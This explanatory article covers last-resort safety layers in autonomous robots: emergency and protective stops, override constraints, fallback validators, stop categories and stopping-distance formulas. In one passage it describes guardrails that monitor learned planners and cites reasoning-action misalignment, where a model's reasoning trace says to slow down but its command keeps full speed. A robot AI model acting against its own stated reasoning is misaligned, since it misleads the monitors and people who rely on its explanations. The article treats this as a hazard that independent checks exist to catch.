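# Emergency stops, override constraints and fallback validators in autonomous robots

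## What the last-resort layers are and how they work together

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts without a person steering it. Its planner, which in newer robots is often a large learned model, chooses the actions. Testing cannot cover every situation the robot will encounter in a warehouse or on a street, so robots also have last-resort layers, mechanisms that prevent harm when the planner is wrong.

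The three main last-resort layers are emergency stops, override constraints and fallback validators. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. It takes priority over all other functions and stays in force until someone resets it. An override constraint is a limit that the robot enforces on its own commands regardless of the planner's output, such as a maximum speed near people. A fallback validator accepts or rejects a decision the planner proposes. If it rejects the decision, it hands control to a fallback controller, which is a simple, well-tested controller whose only function is to bring the robot to a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the robot can stay without causing harm. For a wheeled warehouse robot, this usually means standing still. For road vehicles, the usual term for a safe state is "minimal risk condition".

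Research papers use other names for some of these layers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. Both are override constraints. The paper uses "runtime assurance" to mean a monitor that switches from a learned controller to a trusted backup. The monitor is a fallback validator, and the backup is its fallback controller.

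### From sensor to motor

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a robot's control system as a loop in which sensors send signals to a computer and the computer sends commands back to the machine. On a mobile robot, the computer's work has three stages. Perception turns laser and camera readings into an estimate of where the robot is and what is around it. Planning picks a route or a next action. Control turns that choice into speed and steering commands for the motors. In some newer systems, a vision-language-action model merges these stages by turning camera images and instructions into robot movements in one step, so there may be no separate plan to inspect.

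*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts one checkpoint after planning and another after control. The first, the "decision gate", checks plans for problems such as a misread instruction. The second, the "action gate", constrains individual commands just before they reach the motors. A fallback validator sits roughly at the decision gate, but it responds to a failed plan by bringing in another controller, while the decision gate sends the plan back for replanning or to the user. An override constraint sits at the action gate. The emergency stop acts further down, on motor power and brakes. Beside it is the protective stop, which the safety system triggers itself, for example when a person comes too close.

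| Layer | Acts on | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback validator | Proposed plan or action | A failed check | Fallback controller takes over |
| Override constraint | Speed and steering commands | A command outside the limit | Robot receives a reduced or altered command |
| Protective stop | Motors and brakes | The safety system, e.g. a laser scanner | Robot halts |
| Emergency stop | Motor power and brakes | A person | Robot halts until someone resets it |

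The action gate checks commands as they go out, because a sound plan can become dangerous half a second later, when a wheel slips or somebody moves. The decision gate checks the plan earlier. Kim and colleagues argue that without this earlier check, the action gate has to compensate for plans that were wrong from the start, and the robot stops more often than it needs to. The decision gate may be slow, especially if it relies on a large model of its own, so in their design the action gate can apply more cautious limits until the decision gate finishes.

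The calculations that follow all use the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.6 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It starts braking 0.2 s after a sensor detects an obstacle, and it must stop at least 0.3 m from the obstacle. It travels 0.32 m before braking and 0.64 m while braking, so with the clearance it needs 1.26 m. It stops one second after detection.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and ordinary errors

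The two kinds of stop differ in what triggers them and, often, in how they end, though on some robots both leave the machine standing still with red lights showing. MiR's *Types of stop*, a manual page from the warehouse-robot maker Mobile Industrial Robots, describes both. When a laser scanner finds an object in the zone it guards, the robot enters a protective stop, and it drives on by itself after the zone has been clear for two seconds. When someone presses an emergency stop button, electronic switches cut the power to all moving parts. To restart the robot, a person has to release the button and then press a separate restart button. This extra step makes sense because whoever pressed the emergency stop may have seen a danger that no sensor registers, so a clear sensor reading doesn't prove that the danger has passed.

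On the same robots, a protective stop caused by a fault in the safety system does not clear until someone presses the restart button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, requires a manual reset after any stop, whether a button or an interrupted light curtain caused it.

Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Neither can replace the other. According to *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of an ABB robot manual, the emergency stop is a complementary measure and must not replace safeguarding. The emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button.

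Ordinary error handling, such as replanning around a blocked aisle, retrying a failed grasp or pausing a mission, differs from the last-resort layers because its purpose is to get the task finished. In a normal stop on MiR's robots, the moving parts keep their power supply. Even a stop button may count as ordinary error handling. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists the probability of a dangerous failure per hour: 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop, 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ for the laser scanners' detection of people, and 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ for the manual stop button on the control panel. By those figures, the manual stop button is about 77 times as likely to fail dangerously as the emergency stop.

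Error handling also depends on working software. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a robot operating system that checks the results of its actions and retries them, but keeps torque limits, watchdogs (timers that react when a program stops responding) and hardware emergency stops on the robot itself. These safeguards remain active if the higher-level software or the connection to it fails.

### Simple, independent and impossible to bypass

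The main argument for keeping a last-resort layer simple is that it has to act correctly when the planner is wrong, and someone has to be able to establish beforehand that it will. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a separate safety system that is about as simple as possible. It has one rule: if the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The program has a single plan, and a model checker (software that works through the states another program can reach) can verify it.

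That proof can establish only that the program issues the stop command. Whether the robot stops in time depends on its speed and brakes. The example robot needs 0.96 m to stop, so under a rule that triggers a stop 5 cm from an obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at almost full speed.

Simplicity also limits which hazards a layer can catch. A filter that works from distances and speeds cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, as Kim and colleagues point out. Unlike Safe-ROS, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot that does many different jobs may need guardrails with an equally broad understanding of safety. Such guardrails would themselves be large models and hard to verify. Layering eases this conflict but doesn't remove it, since broad but fallible checks can screen plans while the layers nearest the motors stay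 simple enough to prove correct.

The second requirement is independence. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the guardrail shares no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a practical benefit of independence: if the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) is attached to the check instead of the planner, engineers could retrain or replace the planner without repeating the argument. The same paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such checks breaks the conditions this depends on. Swapping planners behind an unchanged check is therefore not automatically safe.

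*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures independence as the fraction of critical hazards that have at least one barrier whose action does not rely on the learned policy. Such barriers include safety-rated stops, mechanical limits and separately enforced speed restrictions. A robot with such a barrier for 17 of its 20 critical hazards would score 0.85. The list of the other three hazards, where safety still depends on the model, is probably more useful than the score.

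The third requirement is that the planner cannot bypass the layer, so every plan or command must pass through the check before it reaches the hardware. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for software that runs robot agents, lets a planner add restrictions but not remove any that a lower safety layer has imposed. If information that matters for safety is missing, the action does not go ahead.

Kim and colleagues accept that training the planner to be safe improves its typical behaviour, but they object to relying on this training instead of the outer layers. Without those layers, if a well-trained model fails in a situation that its training did not cover, nothing outside the model can stop the bad command from reaching the motors.

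### What a shared part takes away

Two layers that look separate on a diagram may depend on the same component, so a single fault in that component can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A shared sensor is the most direct way for a planner and its filter to fail together. If a corrupted camera image shows an empty aisle, a filter that reads the same image will also register the aisle as empty and approve the planner's command. *Towards Safe World Models* extends the point to shared maps and to a model's internal representation of the scene. Two models from different companies may also make the same mistakes if their training data overlap.

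A layer that runs on a shared computer may start responding late before it fails in any other way. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overheating, which slows a processor and delays control, and processor faults, which interrupt execution. For the example robot, a delay of 0.19 s uses up all 0.3 m of clearance.

Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, includes a partly independent layer called *Collision Monitor*. It reads the sensors directly and slows or stops the robot when obstacle points appear in a set zone. It bypasses the planners and their map, so an outdated map does not affect it. It is a good override constraint but a poor substitute for a protective stop, because it runs as software on an ordinary processor, accepts data from sensors that lack a safety rating, and, according to its documentation, has no hard real-time safety certification.

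Sharing a power supply with the planner is a bigger risk for last-resort layers that need power to make the robot safe. MiR's robots have spring-applied brakes that stop them when the power is cut, so an emergency stop loses little by sharing a supply. A fallback controller that has to steer the robot to the side of an aisle can't work if that supply fails. A walking robot also needs power to its motors to stay upright, which is why the humanoid study defines its safe state as standing in balance.

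### Explanations as a source of warnings

The layers so far react to plans, commands and sensor readings. A further possible source of warnings is an explanation, an account of why the planner acts as it does. Suppose the example robot approaches the end of a shelf. Three kinds of explanation might reveal a problem:

- A heat map colours the camera image according to how strongly each region influenced the planner's output. If all the colour lies on the pallet the robot is heading for, the shelf edge probably played no part.
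- A written scene description might read "clear aisle, no people" while the laser scanner registers an object two metres ahead.
- A reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before it chooses an action, might mention that someone could step out and that the robot should slow down. The command that follows is 1.6 m/s.

The last mismatch is an example of what Sinha and colleagues call reasoning-action misalignment. The term also covers the reverse case, in which the robot does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. The usefulness of any such warning depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the action.

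A machine can use an explanation to intervene, for example by having the fallback validator reject any plan whose trace contradicts its command, or a person can read the explanation and decide what to do. Which is possible depends largely on the time available. Nobody can study a heat map in the second that the example robot needs to stop, so people are better suited to less urgent decisions, such as whether a robot that has halted three times at the same shelf should go back into service. Sinha and colleagues also warn that overcautious requests for help can overwhelm operators and add delay.

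For both uses, the explanation usually comes from the planner or from the same camera images, so it fails the test of independence. The asymmetry in RegenHarness suggests that an explanation may add a reason to stop, but a reassuring one should never cancel a stop that another layer has triggered.

### One person, one shelf

Now let a person step out from behind that shelf, two metres in front of the robot, and stand still in surprise.

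The first chance to prevent harm comes before the person is visible. The planner proposes to pass the shelf at 1.6 m/s, and the fallback validator will accept the plan if it only compares the route with the map. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a similar case in a warehouse aisle, where an outdated map or a hidden pallet makes the route look free. A check on the instruction passes it because moving to a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller may accept the command because it uses the same map. Neither checks whether the robot's information about the aisle is reliable enough to act on. A validator that checked this would reject the plan, and the fallback controller would slow the robot before the corner. On most days nobody is behind the shelf, so the intervention is a false stop, meaning one made when there was no hazard.

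Suppose the validator accepts and the person then appears. At 1.6 m/s, the robot would reach them in 1.25 s. An override constraint can keep the robot at least two seconds from any collision, a setting that Nav2 offers. Here it cuts the permitted speed to 1.0 m/s and lowers it further as the gap closes.

If that software has frozen and the robot is still following the old command, the protective stop is the next layer. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes guarded zones that grow as the robot drives faster. For the example robot at full speed, the zone must reach at least 1.26 m ahead. The robot comes within that distance of the person 0.46 s after the person appears, then brakes and stops 0.3 m away.

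The scanner can also miss things. MiR warns that its protective zones do not account for people's feet. If the scanner misses someone, a person nearby has to press the emergency stop. If the button acts as quickly as the scanner, a colleague has the same 0.46 s to press it and preserve the clearance, or 0.65 s to prevent contact. Someone with a hand already on the button might press it in time. Anyone else would be too late to prevent this collision, but the emergency stop can still keep the robot from pushing on or driving off again while people help the person it has struck.

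## Choosing the state the robot should stop in

Every stop described so far ended with a wheeled robot standing still on a level floor. An arm holding a crate, a walking robot and a drone are harder to stop safely. For each, the designer must decide how the robot comes to rest and whether its motors stay powered afterwards. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories based on these two choices.

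### Stop categories and drive functions

A category 0 stop removes motor power immediately. After that, only friction, gravity and any brakes that close by themselves act on the machine, so the standard calls it an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to a halt, then removes the power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold it in place.

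The stopping distance in a category 0 stop depends largely on the brakes. The example robot normally needs 0.64 m to brake from 1.6 m/s. If it lost motor power and had no brakes, rolling resistance might slow it at 0.15 m/s², and it would coast for about 8.5 m. MiR pairs the category 0 stop with spring-applied brakes.

Designers usually build these stops from functions inside the motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor. A separate standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines them.

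| Stop category | Motor power while slowing | Motor power at standstill | Drive function | Emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off | Safe torque off | Yes |
| 1 | On | Off | Safe stop 1 | Yes |
| 2 | On | On | Safe stop 2 | Only under an exception |

Safe torque off keeps the drive from turning the motor, but it doesn't disconnect the drive from its supply. Some parts may stay live, so safe torque off is not enough to protect someone repairing the wiring. It also doesn't hold up a load, so the robot needs a brake for that.

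Safe stop 1 brakes the motor and then applies safe torque off. Some versions monitor the motor during braking and remove torque as soon as it deviates from the planned slowdown. A simpler version removes torque after a fixed time, regardless of what the motor has done. If the example robot used a fixed wait of 1 s, slightly longer than its normal braking time of 0.8 s, and a fault kept the motor running at full speed, the robot would travel 1.6 m before losing torque. It would then travel another 0.64 m on its spring-applied brakes, for a total of 2.24 m, or three and a half times the normal braking distance.

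Safe stop 2 brakes the motor and then monitors its position while the motor holds still. If the motor drifts too far, the drive reacts, usually by removing torque.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. IEC 60204-1 makes an exception where cutting the power would add danger. The motors may then stay powered after the stop, provided that something monitors the standstill and, if the standstill fails, removes the power without creating a new hazard. An arm with good brakes can meet that condition. An upright walking robot probably can't, because it falls when it loses power. The exception lets it stand under power, but it still needs a posture in which losing power does no harm.

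ISO 13850, the standard for the emergency stop function, adds requirements that hold whichever category the designer picks. The function must be available at all times and override all others. It must not interfere with other protective devices or with equipment for freeing someone who is trapped. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable. It must latch when pressed, and it must not be able to latch without sending the stop command. The 2015 edition also requires at least performance level c, on a reliability scale from a to e. MiR lists level d for its emergency stop.

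### When standing still without power is unsafe

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that halting a physical action halfway can create risks, so engineering teams should approve the exit states in advance. This probably means one exit state for each phase of a task. A robot about to pick up a kettle can just stop, but one pouring from it has to tilt it back first.

For a wheeled warehouse robot, standing still with the brakes on is right almost everywhere. The exceptions are when it stops across a fire exit, on a ramp too steep for its brakes, or on somebody's foot, where the brakes would keep the person trapped. MiR fits a manual brake-release switch that also triggers a category 0 stop, so rescuers can push the robot away without the motors starting up.

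When an arm is holding a load, both the joints and the grip must be made safe. If the joints lose power, the brakes take a moment to hold. A load in free fall for 0.1 s drops about 5 cm, which matters if someone's hand is underneath. The joints can instead brake under power before it is cut (category 1) or keep holding under power (category 2). A vacuum gripper can drop its load when the pump stops, while a spring-closed gripper keeps hold of the load and of any finger caught in it. A sensible default is to hold the load when power fails and provide a way to open the gripper by hand. If there is time and a clear surface below, the arm can also set the load down before it stops.

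A drone has no safe way to stay in the air without power. It can hover, fly back to its launch point, land where it is, or cut its motors and fall, with or without a parachute. Hovering gives the drone more time but drains the battery, and it usually depends on a position signal, which may be what failed. Flying back needs that signal too, and a clear route. Landing immediately needs less, but the drone could come down on a road or in a lake. Cutting the motors is the last resort. A 2 kg drone that falls from 30 m hits the ground at about 24 m/s if air resistance is small, so cutting the motors makes sense only if the ground below is empty and flying on would be worse, for instance because the drone is heading towards an airport.

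A car standing still in a traffic lane is a hazard because other cars are coming up behind it. A driver following at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, which is farther than drivers can see around many bends. The car can stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, pull over to the shoulder, or drive on slowly to the next exit. Each option leaves the car in a safer place than the one before but needs more of the car to be working. A car that has lost its forward sensors may have no better option than to brake in its lane.

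Moving to a safer place before stopping can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software must identify the reason for stopping before it selects a place to stop, because pulling over is a good default after a sensor fault but dangerous after a collision.

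### Stopping a robot that has to balance

If a 70 kg walking robot loses power and topples, so that its centre of mass drops from 0.9 m above the floor to 0.2 m, it releases about 480 joules. If the same robot walked into someone at 1.6 m/s, it would carry about 90 joules. Cutting the power to prevent a collision could therefore cause a much harder blow.

The third generation of Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot made by the US company Agility Robotics, at first had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and gave the robot a category 1 stop, which also acts when the link fails. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their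 power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Even so, the company kept these robots behind barriers. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Agility's product chief Melonee Wise explains that a wheeled robot can rely on keeping its distance from everything, but a humanoid has to touch things to do its job.

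The fifth generation of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid is supposed to work without barriers. The company announced it on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The robot watches for people and reacts by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the release, as quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026). The company's technology chief told Ars Technica that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. In the company's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026).

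Kneeling reduces both the energy and the reach of a fall. If it lowers the 70 kg robot's centre of mass to 0.5 m, a fall releases about 200 joules, compared with 480 from standing. Digit 5 can handle shelves 2.2 m high, so if it toppled from standing with its arms up, its hands could land roughly that far from its feet. Kneeling counts as a category 1 stop if the robot cuts its leg motors once it is down, and as a category 2 stop if it stays ready to stand up again.

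Kneeling requires working legs, a working balance controller and enough time, and it starts only if the robot has detected the person. A robot with a failed knee motor needs another way to stop safely, such as standing still on both feet while people keep clear. It may also be able to power off only some of its joints. For example, it could let its arms go limp and keep its legs powered, provided the arms aren't carrying anything. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes a robot that recognises a person and powers off parts of itself.

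There is little public evidence yet that any of this protects people. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Those hours therefore show little about how the robot behaves next to a person. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027. It will also have outside help from FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company, including a pendant that a manager can use to stop a robot. After the earlier falls, a buyer would naturally ask what the robot does when the pendant loses its connection.

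There is also no finished standard for judging such a robot. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the future ISO 25785-1, covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The listing by ISS, the Serbian standards institute, still had it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and consultation on it had begun (stage 30.20). National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish the standard. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will deal with fitting the robots into particular applications. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, including how to handle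 falls, and that work on standards lags behind the technology.

### The fallback ladder

A robot can't always reach the safe state its designer prefers, so it may need a fallback ladder, which is a list of responses it tries in order until one works. A response helps only if it works without the part that failed. If four responses all rely on the same camera, a camera failure disables all four.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a fallback ladder for robots of many types. A planner generates 8 or 16 short action sequences, and an override constraint discards any that break that particular robot's limits. If none remain, the robot uses the ladder.

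| Response | What the robot does | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Performs a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance | Brakes, and a correct model of the load and the free space |
| Recover | Reverses to the last position where it had an acceptable action | Drive motors, a record of recent positions, clear space behind |
| Replan | Asks the planner for more and more varied actions over a shorter period | Planner and sensors |
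| Ask a person | Requests remote control and saves what the sensors recorded | Radio link, and someone free to answer |

If the example robot's laser scanner fails, it can still brake and ask a person for help. Reversing would be blind, and replanning would rely on the missing scanner data. If the radio fails, the robot can't call for help and needs a local signal, such as a flashing light. A robot can therefore store a list of responses for each type of fault, leaving out those the fault disables.

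The order of the responses is odd. Zhong and colleagues design the safe stop to be always available, so a robot that tried responses only until one succeeded would stop and never reach the other three. Presumably "succeeds" means that the robot has an acceptable action again. On that reading, only the safe stop makes the robot safe, and the other responses get it back to work. The sequence then has no response if the safe stop itself fails. On the example robot, that response would be the spring-applied brakes, which close without software or electricity.

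Stopping first suits a warehouse robot. It suits other robots only if engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre for every state in which the robot may operate, a condition that Zhong and colleagues set. A car on a motorway can't meet that condition by braking in its lane. It should probably first slow down and head for the shoulder, or ask the driver to take over if there is time, and stop in its lane only when nothing else works. A drone can hover while it waits for a person, but it has to land before the battery runs out, even if nobody has answered. A walking robot might stand still, then kneel, and if it must fall, fall away from people.

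The recover step should also be restricted so that a robot that has touched a person stays where it is unless someone at the scene decides otherwise. Reversing out of a narrow aisle is harmless, but a robot that moves after a collision may drag someone, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over.

Zhong and colleagues tested their whole system in simulation on a set of long tasks for a robot arm. Its completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of a version with only the override constraint. The comparison doesn't show whether their order of responses is the best one, and tests of an arm on a table can't show what would happen on a staircase or a road. They also call for reporting how often the robot reaches each response alongside how often it collides. That should apply to any ladder of responses, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't much use.

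### Reset and restart

ISO 13850 requires a person to release an emergency stop by hand at the button that triggered it. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must never cause one. The person releasing the button is therefore close enough to look at the robot before anyone restarts it.

Whether a protective stop may clear on its own depends on its cause. If a scanner stopped the robot because of a person, an empty zone is fairly good evidence that the person has left, and MiR lets its robots drive on after two seconds. That evidence is weaker if someone can stand close to the robot outside the scanner's field of view. If the robot stopped because it was going too fast, an empty zone is no evidence that the fault has gone. On MiR's robots, a person has to press the restart button after overspeed, a change of operating mode, or a manual brake release.

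External equipment, such as a switch on a gate, can also trigger an emergency stop on these robots by dropping a signal from 24 volts to zero. A cut cable therefore stops the robot instead of disabling the emergency stop. Once the signal returns, someone still has to press restart.

According to MiR's figures, the restart function is as likely to fail dangerously as the manual stop button, which makes it far less reliable than the emergency stop. Anyone who has to reach under a stopped robot should leave the emergency stop button pressed in rather than count on nobody touching the restart button. For repairs, it is safer to disconnect the battery as well.

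The software needs its own reset. A planner like the one in Zhong and colleagues' design produces action sequences up to two seconds long. If the example robot resumed a leftover second of an old sequence at full speed, it would drive 1.6 m based on how the scene looked before the stop. After a reset, the robot should discard all old commands, take fresh sensor readings and start from zero speed. If it was carried or pushed while stopped, it also has to work out where it is.

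A walking robot needs more room to restart, because standing up moves its whole body through space that a person may have entered while it knelt. Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move. These signals help people who can step aside, but someone crouching beside the robot to look at its knee may not be able to. The person at the restart button should therefore check the floor around the robot first.

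## Calculating whether the robot can stop in time

A safe state protects a person only if the robot reaches it in time. That depends on the robot's speed, the delay before it starts to brake, and how hard it brakes.

### Stopping distance and an approaching person

During the delay, the robot keeps its full speed v and covers v × t, where t is the length of the delay. During braking, its speed falls steadily to zero. It therefore averages v/2 for a time of v/a, where a is the braking rate, and covers v²/2a. Together:

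stopping distance = v × t + v²/2a

For the example robot, this gives 0.32 m + 0.64 m = 0.96 m. At 3.2 m/s, twice the speed, the reaction distance doubles to 0.64 m and the braking distance quadruples to 2.56 m, so the robot needs 3.20 m to stop.

The 1.26 m in the earlier example applies to a person standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in the second the robot needs to stop, so the robot must detect them from at least 2.56 m away, or 2.86 m with the clearance.

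| Robot speed | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Separation needed, with clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.4 s | 1.06 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.6 s | 1.58 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.96 m | 1.0 s | 2.86 m |
| 3.2 m/s | 3.20 m | 1.8 s | 6.38 m |

Suppose the person who steps out from behind the shelf, two metres ahead, keeps walking towards the robot instead of standing still. The robot and the person collide 0.7 s after detection, while the robot is still moving at 0.6 m/s. To stop with its full clearance, the robot would have to approach the shelf at just under 1.1 m/s.

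*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the usual form of this calculation assumes constant speed during the delay and then uniform braking. But real brakes need a moment to reach full force, and wheels can slip on a wet floor. The braking rate should therefore come from tests on the actual floor with the heaviest load.

### The formula in the standards

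ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share their workspace with people, contains the same calculation with three more terms. It belongs to a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always keep a minimum distance from people while it moves:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the separation needed. Sh is the distance the person covers until the robot has stopped, Sr is the distance the robot covers during the delay, and Ss is the distance it covers while braking. For the example robot, Sh is 1.6 m, Sr is 0.32 m and Ss is 0.64 m. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor registers it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The example robot's 0.3 m clearance has to cover C, Zd and Zr together.

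The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made the formula binding by moving it into a mandatory annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). It also adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, and requires the instruction handbook to state response times. Warehouse robots without arms fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, but the same physics applies to them.

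The reach term, C, depends on how small an object the sensor can detect. For light curtains, which are rows of light beams across an opening, C in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects down to 14 mm adds nothing, while one that detects objects only down to 30 mm adds 128 mm.

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) compared a depth camera's estimates of a person's position with markers on the person's body. Within 4 m of the camera, the best method located body parts to within 15 cm in depth. Beyond 5 m, they advise allowing for errors of more than 0.5 m, which is more than the example robot's clearance. To check the robot's own position, they compared their model of the arm with the manufacturer's and found average differences of 7 to 11 mm, although the arm can return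 to a position within 0.1 mm.

The formula also depends on an assumed human speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the standard values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. Someone running toward the example robot at 3 m/s would need to be 4.26 m away when it detects them, so a zone sized for walking doesn't protect them.

In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) applied the full formula to a FANUC industrial arm. With the arm's tip moving at 2 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.44 m during the 0.4 s of sensing and computing. It shrinks by another 1.33 m during the 0.512 s of braking. Reach and position errors add 0.2 m, for a total of 2.97 m. Nearly half of this comes from the delay before the arm starts to brake, and halving that delay would shorten the total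 by 0.72 m.

They then ran 12 checks with the arm moving at only 0.2 m/s. The robot avoided a collision every time, but in three it stopped closer to the person than the required 0.2 m. In one of those three, the scanner had not detected the person's hands, and in another it detected them too late. The formula can't correct for either error, because its calculation starts at the moment of detection.

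### Where the delay comes from

The delay has several parts, and their lengths vary widely between systems. The table compares the FANUC arm, monitored by a laser scanner, with the walking robot in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which works behind a light curtain. The figures are a mix of measurements, data-sheet values and settings.

| Part | Walking robot, light curtain | FANUC arm, laser scanner |
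|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 11 ms | 200 ms |
| Computing | 19–50 ms | 200 ms |
| Communication | 35–59 ms | Not listed separately |
| Mechanical stop | 300–1,000 ms | 512 ms |
| Total | 365–1,120 ms | 912 ms |

A faster sensor would hardly help the walking robot, because it needs most of the total time to stop without falling. The FANUC arm's scanner completes fewer than five scans a second, so replacing it with a faster one would help a great deal.

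An average delay can hide the worst case. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of their camera system by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to run most of its steps twice. A slow step therefore adds almost twice its duration to the worst-case delay, which is one reason to keep large models out of this chain of steps.

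The result also depends on when the timing starts. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) used an overhead camera to stop a small robot arm. They calculated a separation of 0.8 m from an average reaction time of 28 ms and the manufacturer's stopping time of 400 ms. In tests, the arm stopped much faster, averaging 64 ms with one person present and 76 ms with two. They conclude that the arm will always stop in time, because a person entering the stop zone would need 86 ms to reach it even at full stretch.

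However, they started timing only when the vision system reported that someone was in the stop zone. That leaves 10 ms for taking the picture and finding the person in it, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 33 ms for each one. The system also missed people in the stop zone 8.5% of the time. The arm never stretched fully during its task, so there was some margin in practice, but the measurements don't support a guarantee that it would stop in time.

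### Payload, speed and reach

A single stopping time is rarely enough to describe a robot. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* graphs stopping time and distance for each of the company's robot arms at about a third, two thirds and all of the maximum speed, and at the same fractions of the maximum payload. For each combination, the graphs use the arm extension that takes longest to stop.

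A payload increases the distance and time the example robot needs to stop. Suppose the robot weighs 200 kg empty, its 2 m/s² deceleration is measured without a load, and its brakes deliver a fixed force. With 100 kg on board, it decelerates at 1.33 m/s². Its stopping distance grows from 0.96 m to 1.28 m and its stopping time from 1.0 s to 1.4 s. The separation needed for an approaching person rises from 2.86 m to 3.82 m, mostly because the person walks farther while the robot is stopping.

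Reach has an even stronger effect on an arm. If a light arm with a load at its end extends to twice the length, it turns through four times the angle before stopping, given the same joint speed and braking torque. The load also moves twice as far per degree, so it travels eight times as far before it stops. Epson gives stopping distances in degrees, so users have to convert them. A 20° stop moves a gripper 17 cm if it is half a metre from the joint, and 35 cm if it is a metre away.

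To allow for a single fault, Epson adds 500 ms to the stopping time and assumes that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. An approaching person covers 0.8 m in that half second. If a designer leaves faults out of the calculation, the zone may therefore be too small when one occurs.

Always assuming the worst-case stopping time is safe but causes false stops. Podgorelec and colleagues used the stopping time for top speed and a 25 kg load, although their arm was moving slowly and carrying 0.5 kg. The arm could have stopped much faster than they assumed, so it sometimes stopped for people who were still at a safe distance.

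### Wireless stops and lost signals

The radio link in a wireless emergency stop adds to the delay. The handheld transmitter sends messages continuously, and the robot stops if they cease. If the robot stopped only when it received a stop message, a flat battery in the transmitter could disable the emergency stop without anyone noticing. Hartmann and colleagues report that, for wireless control pendants, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires signal-loss detection and unique identification of the robot under control.

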